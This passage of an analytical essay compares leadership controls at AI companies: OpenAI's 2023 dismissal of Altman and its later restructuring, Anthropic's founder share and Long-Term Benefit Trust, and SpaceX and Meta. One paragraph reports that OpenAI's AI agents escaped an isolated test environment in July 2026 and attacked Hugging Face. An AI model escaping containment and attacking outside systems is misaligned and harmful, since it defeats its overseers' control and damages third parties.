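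Loyalty to Altman cannot explain every signature. Murati, whose name comes first on the letter, had supplied most of the evidence against him, and Sutskever, who also signed, had wanted to dismiss him for at least a year. So two of the best-informed signatories wanted Altman back despite serious complaints about him. Many junior staff may well have been devoted to him, but the letter does not show who signed out of loyalty.

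It is harder to judge how much money mattered. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, but he was not a typical employee. Employees would have wanted OpenAI to survive whether they cared only about their shares or only about the company's work. It would help to compare signing rates between early staff with millions of dollars in shares to sell and recent hires with almost none, but nobody has published that comparison.

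Toner said on the podcast that many employees were afraid to oppose Altman and had heard that the company would be destroyed unless he returned. Business Insider reported in December 2023, citing unnamed staff, that some had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft. Once Altman's return looked likely later in the week, an undecided employee had little to lose by signing, and her future boss could see if she hadn't. A secret ballot would have shown how much this pressure mattered.

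Shear's reaction is the best evidence that the lack of explanation mattered. He had no OpenAI shares to sell and owed his job to the directors who had dismissed Altman. Yet he threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. He was not entirely neutral, because he had known Altman since 2005, when both joined the first group of start-ups at the investment firm Y Combinator. Still, the board was unlikely to persuade 700 anxious employees if it could not satisfy its own interim chief executive.

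The board's failure to explain the dismissal and the staff's fear that the company would collapse fit these facts best, while money and pressure probably added signatures. The letter is strong evidence that a united staff with jobs waiting at another employer can defeat a board, but weak evidence about what staff would do if a board gave specific, checked reasons for a dismissal. The details that came out in 2024 and 2026 prompted no comparable revolt against Altman, but by then he was firmly back in charge and the workforce had grown several times over.

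### What the investors wanted

Microsoft would have made the same offer to hire OpenAI's staff whether it wanted Altman free of any board, wanted to protect its investment, or feared that a competitor such as Google would hire them first.

Microsoft's statement on the first day is better evidence. If Microsoft had insisted on Altman, it would probably have protested on Friday, but it endorsed his replacement. It began hiring only when OpenAI's staff seemed likely to leave. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also said that OpenAI's governance had to change, and Microsoft then accepted a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024. This suggests that Microsoft mainly wanted a stable supplier and no more surprises. An investor with those goals might accept a well-prepared dismissal, but would be unlikely to start one over a leader's secrecy while the products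 kept arriving.

Less is known about the other investors' reasons. Thrive Capital had agreed to buy shares in a company led by Altman, so it had a financial reason to want him back, whatever it thought of the charity's powers. Investors could not vote, but this barely mattered because OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power to train and run its models, and its staff needed a buyer for their shares.

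### Opposing lessons from the defeat

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, concluded that a company serious about a social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, summarised his argument in December 2023. He doubts that unusual company structures can resist the profit motive for long. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the shift towards profit "amoral drift". Tallarita argues that directors need more than independence. They also need some reason to pursue the social goal, perhaps from outside scrutiny of their decisions, and they should see AI's risks differently from the people building it. He suspects that the board that dismissed Altman, which included several AI experts, was too close to the developers' way of thinking.

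The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson, that boards insulated from investors are unstable. By that reasoning, OpenAI's directors were legally free to ignore investors but could not do so in practice, and this was bound to become clear as soon as they did something investors hated.

Both readings fit the defeat, so the disagreement is about whether anyone could have bound the investors in advance. OpenAI might, for example, have asked Microsoft to promise not to recruit its staff for a year after any change of chief executive. Staff would then have had no single employer ready to take them all, which would have weakened their threat to leave together. But Microsoft would have had little reason to agree, competition law restricts such promises, and Google or Amazon could have offered to hire the staff instead. Tallarita himself seems to expect private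 solutions to fall short. He says their best hope is to make safety profitable, and that governments will have to deal with catastrophic risks.

Fried and Reiter's reading would be more convincing if the directors had prepared their case well and still lost. They had one unchecked memo, no support among the managers and no plan for the Monday after the dismissal. An insulated board might do better if it named a successor, commissioned an independent inquiry and gave staff a written explanation, but it would still need computing power and money immediately.

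### The new structure

OpenAI set up an advisory Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman led it with other directors, according to Roth in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. The committee became an independent body that September, and The Verge confirmed that Altman was no longer a member.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after outside criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the charity "will remain in control". OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. According to OpenAI, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and received a 26% stake in it and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than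 tenfold after 15 years.

The attorneys general required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) applies this rule to every decision of the safety and security committee, which can stop a product's release. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to serve only on the Foundation's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

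Robert Weissman, a consumer advocate, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because the charity had never imposed its values on the business. The November 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do that, and its failure supports his pessimism better than a lack of attempts would.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, counts this in OpenAI's favour. So the committee looks like a real control on leadership for releases. But Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, so there is no evidence of what would happen if Altman refused to wait.

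The committee's authority over leaders in other matters is much less clear. A chief executive could use an unreleased model for his own ends, or have a secret loyalty trained into one, without releasing anything. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, which might cover such conduct, but OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out what needs the committee's approval.

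It might not find out in any case. In a September 2026 update, the group Not For Private Gain said it had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" at the trial. The group also asked what the committee had known before July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The group's members are critics arguing a case, but they rate the company as compliant on several points and admit that much of the evidence is not public. Their main complaint is that the directors depend on management to tell them what is happening, and Toner made a similar complaint about 2023.

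The Foundation partly answered the critics that month by appointing Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. It announced that he would join its board and the committee, and attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. He therefore appears to be the second Foundation-only director that the attorneys general required, and he can hear directly what managers tell the company's directors.

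Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years. He wrote that his joining the board neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify. He is concerned about AI systems that escape human control rather than leaders who misuse them, but a director who knows how models are trained is better placed to notice an odd explanation for a training run.

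### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

Under Delaware law, a corporation's board ordinarily chooses its chief executive, so OpenAI Group's directors can dismiss Altman by majority vote. If they refuse, the Foundation can replace them with directors who will. Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation as having the "sole power to appoint" the company's directors and "the power to remove" them, but does not specify whether other shareholders could also remove them.

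In practice, both routes depend on nearly the same people, because the company's directors, including Altman, also sit on the Foundation's board. Suppose ten people served on both boards and two, such as Kolter and Christiano, served only on the Foundation's. Dismissal by the company's board would take six of the ten votes. Replacing the company's directors would take seven of the Foundation board's twelve votes, so the two Foundation-only directors would need to persuade only five of the ten. Each additional Foundation-only director would make a dismissal a little easier.

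The Foundation also has more to lose than the old charity's independent directors did. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, so a crisis that halved the company's value would cost it about $100 billion that it could otherwise give away. Directors who cared about the Foundation's charitable work might hesitate to risk such a crisis for that reason alone. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

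The rule that directors may consider only the mission could counteract this, but it applies only to safety and security matters. The 2023 board's complaint was about honesty, and WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not stem from concern about product safety. If directors faced the same facts again, a lawyer could plausibly tell them that the rule did not apply and that they should also weigh shareholders' interests. The rule would more clearly apply if the chief executive had lied about a safety test.

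OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that both the Foundation's power over the company's directors and the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

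## How founders keep control, and what they gain by it

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023 because he could not vote them out. Founders who sell shares to the public face a similar danger from shareholders, who ordinarily elect the directors with one vote per share. By then, most founders have sold so much of the company that the other owners could easily outvote them. Lawyers have devised several ways to prevent this.

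### The devices

Founders most often keep control through supervoting shares. The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares that carry ten votes each, while the public can buy shares that carry one. Suppose a company has 110 shares and its founder owns ten of them, each with ten votes. He has 100 votes and everyone else together has 100, so he can control the company by owning slightly more than 9% of it. He can still lose control if he sells too many shares or the company issues many new ones.

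Controlled-company status lets a company have fewer directors who might oppose its founder, though it gives the founder no extra votes. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to let independent directors set executives' pay and choose candidates for the board. A company counts as controlled, and may opt out of these rules, if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Its audit committee must still be independent.

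A staggered board divides the directors into groups, usually three, and puts only one group up for election each year. An investor who won every election would still need two annual meetings to replace most of the directors. In Delaware, shareholders can usually remove directors at any time without giving a reason, but if the board is staggered they need one, such as misconduct, unless the company's charter says otherwise. This protects a founder only while the directors are on his side, because if they turn against him, it also makes it harder for him to remove them.

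A founder can also choose the law that governs disputes with shareholders, because an American company may incorporate in any state, regardless of where it operates. Most large companies choose Delaware, as Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet did. Elon Musk moved SpaceX, which now owns xAI, from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. (Delaware's supreme court later restored it.) Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

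### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale at $83 each, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote on ordinary matters.

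A single Class F share in Anthropic carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are initially Dario Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders, and gives them no claim on profits. Its number of votes rises and falls with the number held by other shareholders. If they had 10 billion votes, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic then issued another billion shares with one vote each, the Class F share would have about 11.04 billion. The founders could therefore keep their majority however many new shares Anthropic issued, unlike founders who depend on ten-vote shares. Anthropic warned investors of this in its prospectus and added that the founders' interests might differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

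Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the share. Amodei cannot do so alone. This is a weak form of multi-party authorisation at the top of the company, and Meta's shareholders have nothing like it.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the Class F share, elects most of the directors. It does so through its Class T stock, which also lets it remove the directors it elects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five members whose power over the board would grow in stages. The trustees appoint new trustees, and Anthropic announced that their latest choice was Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

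The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, because that decision belongs to the board. If the trust elected four of the board's seven members, those four could dismiss Amodei even if the other three objected. If the four refused, the trust could replace them with people willing to do it. The founders would have no vote at either step, despite their 50.1%.

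The trust exists partly to check the founders, but it has had the side effect of letting one of them take a committee seat that Nasdaq would normally reserve for an independent director. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a controlled company. Anthropic uses the resulting exemption only for its nominating and governance committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this allowed it to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, to that committee. The audit and pay committees are fully independent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

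The founders' control can end, but no date is set. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board then becomes staggered. If exactly three founders remained and still decided by majority, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes, and those two could be the Amodei siblings.

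### Who can overrule the trust

The lawyers who helped to design Anthropic's trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, and that the majority required would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked.

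The same blog's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* then tentatively read the company's charter as letting the trust keep its shares until the trust itself gave them up. Both claims can be true, since voters could still eliminate the shares by amending the charter. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated comparison with that charter and so only a rough guide, found two routes to such an amendment from November 2025. One required 85% of the voting power, and the other required the support of 75% of the founders' voting stock.

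The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who regard boards insulated from investors as unstable, call this override a "kill switch". In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they explain why investors would want one. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states then sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever transferred the local business to an Israeli licensee, who kept selling there. In Fried and Reiter's view, the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's but do not think it resolves the conflict between mission and profit.

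Fried and Reiter were writing in May 2026, before the plan for a Class F share became public, and the power to overrule the trust seems to have passed to different people since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". That would explain the Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders, carry no claim on profits, and vote only on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz's summary does not give the majority required. If half of the employees' votes are enough, the founders could probably overrule the trust whenever they were popular with them, but if it takes 85%, they would need near-unanimity close to that of OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

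A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust chooses that majority. The trust's own position is less clear. The founders cannot abolish it with their 50.1% alone, but they appear to be able to overrule it if enough employees agree.

### Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet compared

Anthropic is unusual among the listed owners of leading AI companies in giving outsiders a formal route to dismissing a founder.

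| Company | Leader | Who chooses most of the directors | Who could dismiss the leader against his will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, co-founder | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the board, which the trust's directors can form alone. The founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk, founder | Musk, through his voting majority | Nobody, unless Musk loses that majority |
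| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, co-founder | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace its members |
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Sundar Pichai, an employee | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together had slightly more than half of the votes in 2025 | The board, or Page and Brin by replacing it |

Meta's directors could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could use his votes to install new directors who would reinstate him. Because the directors know this, they have little reason to try unless his misconduct is so serious that a court or prosecutor is likely to act before he does. Musk held about 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its shares before it merged with xAI, according to filings with the US communications regulator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic, which spread power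 among seven people, with SpaceX, whose 2026 listing concentrated it in Musk.

At Alphabet, Page and Brin control the shareholder vote, but Pichai is chief executive. They can have him dismissed, and he can dismiss Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. So unlike Musk and Zuckerberg, the executives who direct Google's AI work every day have bosses who can remove them. But Page and Brin are themselves hard to constrain. Both are directors, and Brin has returned to working on Google's AI models, so he could in theory ask engineers for a favour that few of them would dare to refuse.

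### Votes without money

Founders' votes would worry other shareholders less if the founders also bore most of the cost of bad decisions. Amodei held about 245 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express, including some options and some shares he can only vote. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after its listing, or 18.1 billion counting options and other promised shares, according to Bercea. Amodei's cash-flow stake, his fraction of the company's gains and losses, is therefore about 1.3% to 1.9%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a report that this is among the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive to take a company public in recent decades.

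Suppose a founder who owns 1.5% of a company wants to do something that would cost it $10 billion, such as keeping an unqualified friend in charge of security or keeping his own use of models out of the logs. His share of the loss would be $150 million, so he gains from going ahead if the freedom or power it brings is worth more than that to him. In general, a founder with a cash-flow stake of *a* gains whenever his private benefit *B* is greater than *aL*, where *L* is the company's loss. A founder with Musk's 42% would bear $4.2 billion of the $10 billion loss, and one with Zuckerberg's roughly 13% would bear about $1.3 billion.

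The same calculation applies to adopting a control on leadership. If such a control would on average save Anthropic $10 billion, a typical shareholder would want it. But a founder would get only $150 million of that and would lose some freedom. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so $150 million is less than 1% of it. A founder could plausibly give up that much to avoid years of asking a colleague's permission.

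Sharing the decision among four founders makes some abuses more expensive. Four founders with 1.5% each would together bear $600 million of the loss, so a founder who wanted to buy the other three's support would need a benefit large enough to compensate them all. Sharing the decision does not help if all four benefit at once, as they would by voting to keep themselves in charge, because each would then weigh their own gain against their own $150 million share of the loss.

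According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. A founder who keeps a fifth of his holding would personally lose only $30 million of the $150 million, and his chosen charities would lose the rest. The pledge makes the money an even weaker restraint on him unless he cares about those charities as much as about his own fortune.

However, a small stake also reduces what a founder personally loses by doing the right thing at the company's expense. A founder who delays a dangerous model at a cost of $10 billion to the company also loses only $150 million. A leader with voting control and a small stake is therefore freer to follow his own wishes, and the outcome depends largely on what they are.

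### Vision or entrenchment

Founders say their aims are worth protecting. The best-known academic defence of this view is *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) by the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani. An entrepreneur may see value in a plan that he cannot prove to investors, because the evidence does not exist yet or because he knows the business better than they do. Investors with power over him might make an honest mistake and stop the plan too soon. If he keeps control and is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares. Henry Ford, for example, left his second car company in 1902 after falling out with its backers, and made his fortune at his third, where he soon acquired a majority of the shares.

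On this view, investors agreed to the founder's control when they bought their shares, so it is not a perk he takes from them. Goshen and Hamdani accept that control also lets a founder enrich himself at investors' expense, and they regard the bargain as a trade between the two risks.

Anthropic's founders make a related argument about a mission rather than a business plan. Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warned in a draft of its prospectus that they might act against shareholders' financial interests, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The mission and those interests can conflict. In early 2026 the US Department of War suggested it could use emergency powers over industry to force Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Bercea notes. Shareholders worried about revenue might well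 have wanted the company to give in. But Anthropic was private then and had no Class F share, so the share cannot explain its response.

The mission argument differs from Goshen and Hamdani's in who benefits. Investors who gave up their votes get rich if a founder's business vision succeeds, but if Anthropic's mission succeeds, most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares, and shareholders bear some of the cost. Investors therefore have less reason to accept the founders' judgement on the mission, and the public, which has the most reason to care about it, has no vote. This makes independent trustees more natural guardians of a mission than founders, who know the technology better but also have careers, reputations and friendships at stake.

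Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that permanent supervoting shares can entrench a founder. He may be the best person to lead the company when it lists, but this becomes less likely every year as markets change and he ages. He still has little reason to leave, because he enjoys all the benefits of control and bears only a fraction of the damage from staying. They point to Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while people close to him argued in court over his mental capacity. Bebchuk and Kastiel want supervoting shares to expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

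Studies suggest that the drawbacks of having two classes of shares grow as a company ages. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth more at listing than similar companies with one class, but that this premium faded, on average, within roughly six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely's *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019) found that older dual-class companies also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and output per worker. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in a 2018 speech that seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a substantial discount to those whose founders' control would expire.

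These studies did not assign share structures at random, so founders who agreed to an expiry date on their control may be more confident or better behaved than those who refused. That would make permanent control look worse than it is. The studies also measure a company's value to its shareholders, whom a founder might not harm by misusing AI for political ends. They are fairly good evidence that founders' control becomes less useful to investors over time, but poor evidence about how often founders abuse it.

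Anthropic's founders would lose control only if enough of them left, so their control could last for decades. This is better than letting a founder's heirs inherit control, but it does not answer Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection, because a founder whose judgement has declined may be the least willing to leave.

### Whether founders and trustees check each other

*What should I say publicly about accountability*, by a business ethics professor, raised the concern that founder control might effectively overtake the trust's power once Anthropic listed. This is only partly right, because the Class F share gives the founders control over what ordinary shareholders would otherwise have decided, while the trust still elects most of the board. The trust is in danger because the founders can apparently overrule it with employees' help.

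Suppose the trustees learn that Amodei lied to them about a training run, and their directors dismiss him. If four of the other founders agree, he cannot use the Class F share to reverse the dismissal. But if most founders think he did nothing wrong, they can ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust. The trust's power would then depend on employees who like their boss, have shares to protect, and may not have seen the evidence.

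The trust is therefore a fairly strong control on a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' confidence. It is much weaker against the more dangerous kind, whose colleagues are loyal or complicit. At FTX, Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues wrote the code that gave his trading firm its privileges. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together and, as The Straits Times notes, have stayed united since.

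The trust's directors could still act before the founders overruled them, because a board can dismiss a chief executive in a day, while a shareholder vote at a listed company normally takes weeks to arrange. In those weeks an interim chief executive could preserve the logs, suspend his predecessor's access to models and commission an inquiry. Even if the founders won the vote, they might have to explain publicly why they were restoring someone whom the inquiry had found to be lying. The trust could thus expose a leader it could not permanently remove, if its directors prepared their case better than OpenAI's did.

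Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. His answer should reassure people who fear a hasty board more than people who hope the trust would act against a popular chief executive.

The founders can also check the trustees. The five trustees choose their own successors, and they could become careless or give in to a government that wanted Anthropic's models for itself. The founders and employees could then overrule them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That may not be a bad thing for constraining leaders, since a former central banker may be better at noticing an evasive executive than at judging a model's safety tests.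 He would still need someone inside the company to tell him what to ask about, though.

This balance disappears once too few founders remain. Anthropic then cancels the employees' Class E shares along with the Class F share, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trustees could dismiss a chief executive much more safely because they would no longer have to fear founders and staff joining forces against them. But far fewer people could stop the trustees if they were wrong.

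## What investors demand of AI companies' governance

Anthropic's founders and trustees hold most of the power over its board, but investors supplied most of its money and can ask for controls on leadership in return. Investors tend to ask for controls that protect their investment, which only partly overlap with those that would protect the public.

Investors' most familiar fear is self-dealing, in which a chief executive enriches himself at the company's expense, for instance by having it buy his brother's start-up for ten times its value. To prevent this, they want independent directors who can dismiss him. Other fears make them wary of such a board. If the company's value depends on the chief executive's skill or fame, investors fear losing him. They also fear that the board might destroy the company by dismissing him, as OpenAI's board nearly did in 2023.

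Misuse of AI against outsiders worries investors only when it costs them money. A chief executive might use an unreleased model to find compromising material about a hostile senator. Shareholders lose money if the public finds out and the company pays a fine or loses customers. But shareholders may gain if nobody finds out and the senator drops a bill that the company disliked.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that requiring two people to approve every sensitive use of a model would cost an AI company $5 billion in delays and prevent misuse that would otherwise do $50 billion of harm on average. If $2 billion of that harm would fall on the company as fines and lost business, the rule leaves the company $3 billion worse off, although the world as a whole gains $45 billion. In general, a control benefits shareholders only if *cH* > *K*, where *H* is the harm it prevents, *c* is the fraction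 of that harm that would fall on the company, and *K* is what the control costs.

Investors' demands on SpaceX, which owns xAI, fit this pattern. In May 2026, a month before its shares began trading, the heads of three large American public pension systems wrote to Elon Musk (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). They asked him to give every share one vote or let his extra votes expire within seven years, and to drop a rule that he could be removed only with his own consent. They also wanted a mostly independent board with a separate chair, independent approval of deals with Musk's other companies, and fewer obstacles to shareholder lawsuits. They complained that Tesla and SpaceX would compete for Musk's attention, but they did not ask who could use xAI's unreleased models or who would check what Musk did with them.

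Several of these demands would also help if Musk misused a model, because directors who did not owe him their seats could dismiss him for that as easily as for self-dealing. The pension systems had less reason to ask for controls that would mainly detect misuse, such as having an outsider read the leaders' logs.

### Contracts, votes and the share price

Investors have the most power over private companies that need another round of funding, because they can bargain over the contract. They commonly ask for a board seat and a list of decisions that need their consent. Fried and Reiter report that, under Anthropic's charter before its listing, some matters could require either the consent of a director elected by certain early investors or the votes of 61% of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors held four of the seven seats, or 57%, so they could not decide such matters alone.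 Anthropic has not published the contract that lists these matters. If dismissing the chief executive was among them, the trust's directors would have needed another director's support.

OpenAI's investors have a weaker right. Holders of two-thirds of the shares that the OpenAI Foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12-month period. The Foundation can immediately choose the replacements, so Fried and Reiter doubt that this right matters much.

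Investors' contractual rights usually end when a company lists, and they then rely mainly on votes, lawsuits and the threat to sell their shares. For example, in 2024 Tesla, where Musk did not have a majority, asked shareholders to reapprove a $56 billion pay package for him that a judge had cancelled. The Business Times' *Musk’s US$56 billion pay package opposed by CalPERS* reports that CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, planned to vote against it. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends how shareholders should vote), urged shareholders to reject the package, while another adviser, Egan-Jones, argued that it was critical to keeping Musk motivated. The shareholders approved it, and many of them were probably more worried about losing Musk than about overpaying him.

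Outside shareholders cannot win a shareholder vote at a company where the founder holds a majority of the votes, and proxy advisers can do little more than embarrass the founder. SpaceX has also restricted shareholder lawsuits. Investors can still apply pressure by paying less for the shares. If buyers paid 10% less for shares in a company that its founders dominate, each Anthropic founder's stake of about $20 billion would lose about $2 billion in value. Leaders would feel this pressure personally, as long as enough buyers cared about governance.

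### Fried and Reiter's case against insulated boards

At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors also have to worry about people who can sacrifice profit for the company's mission without answering to investors. In a May 2026 paper, Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" and use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the chance that the guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission.

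Critics usually predict guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and pays its staff in shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. A company can measure profit and reward managers for it, but nobody can measure how much a decision has benefited humanity. Guardians therefore have no financial reason to judge well, and no owner can replace them for judging badly.

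Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had both profit-seeking investors and guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and they consider two of these arrangements failures. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent board and Unilever settled their disagreements privately for about two decades, until the board decided in 2021 to stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories. During the dispute that followed, sales there continued, Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than the ice cream brand was worth.

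The other failure is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, which they say nearly wiped out the company's investors. Some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors.

A charitable trust controls Hershey and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, and both companies have avoided such crises. Fried and Reiter do not find this reassuring, because the trust needs profits to fund a school and the foundation needs them to fund medical research. Both therefore have interests close to those of ordinary investors.

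The paper's main advice is to give investors a "kill switch" over the guardians, like the one that Anthropic's investors had before its listing. Fried and Reiter expect this to deter unreasonable decisions. They think investors would rarely use it when humanity was really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism. They accept that a kill switch also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They warn regulators not to count on companies to install guardians voluntarily, and point out that unguarded rivals would take up any profitable project that a guarded company abandoned. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

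Three companies are a very small sample, as Fried and Reiter largely concede. A better reply is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the guardians. Unilever would presumably have gone on selling ice cream in the territories if Ben & Jerry's had no independent board. The board failed to advance its mission, but it is much less clear that it set the mission back. Similarly, Altman would have stayed in charge of OpenAI if nobody had tried to dismiss him. OpenAI's investors suffered no lasting loss either, since the company is now worth many times what it was in 2023. The researchers' departures are better evidence of harm to the mission, though some of the researchers might have left anyway.

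A kill switch is also a poor remedy for a dangerous leader, because investors would have to judge a dismissal without knowing what the directors knew. Suppose Anthropic's directors dismissed a chief executive for training a secret loyalty into a model. Investors would see a successful leader suddenly removed, a falling share price, and directors who could not publish all their evidence without compromising the company's security. Many would want to use the kill switch within days. A mandatory 90-day delay, with an independent inquiry before any vote, would reduce this danger and still let investors remove directors who acted foolishly.

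### SpaceX sells shares on Musk's terms

Three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include most of the large American public pension funds, objected to the terms in the company's prospectus. The Council's *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes before the sale at 85.1%. Holders of his class of shares could also elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single share of that class existed, so he might keep control of the board even if he lost his majority of votes. Shareholders could not bring class actions, and they would need a 3% stake, the highest minimum Texas allows, to sue on the company's behalf.

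The sale went ahead on 12 June at $135 a share, valuing SpaceX at $1.77 trillion and raising $75 billion, according to B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026). At that price, a 3% stake cost about $53 billion.

A few investors refused to buy SpaceX shares. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension stayed out because of what its investment chief called a "catastrophic governance structure", and would have done so even if the shares had been reasonably priced, Schwartzkopff reports in *Danish pension fund blacklists SpaceX over 'catastrophic governance'*. The fund manages about $25 billion, too little to reach the 3% threshold even if it had invested everything. Velliv, another Danish pension company, objected to both the valuation and shareholders' limited influence.

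Larger investors mostly behaved differently. *SpaceX IPO* (Jenkins, 2026), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, described their strategy as "buy now, whine later" and cited a report that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had ordered $5 billion of the shares. Jenkins had some sympathy for index funds, which must buy whatever their index includes, but none for investors who were free to stay away. The New York City comptroller, Mark Levine, told Bloomberg (2026) that the pension systems' letter had gone unanswered. He said that blacklisting SpaceX would be unprecedented for his funds, which had only excluded whole sectors, and that he would press for change from within. SpaceX closed its first day 19% above the offer price.

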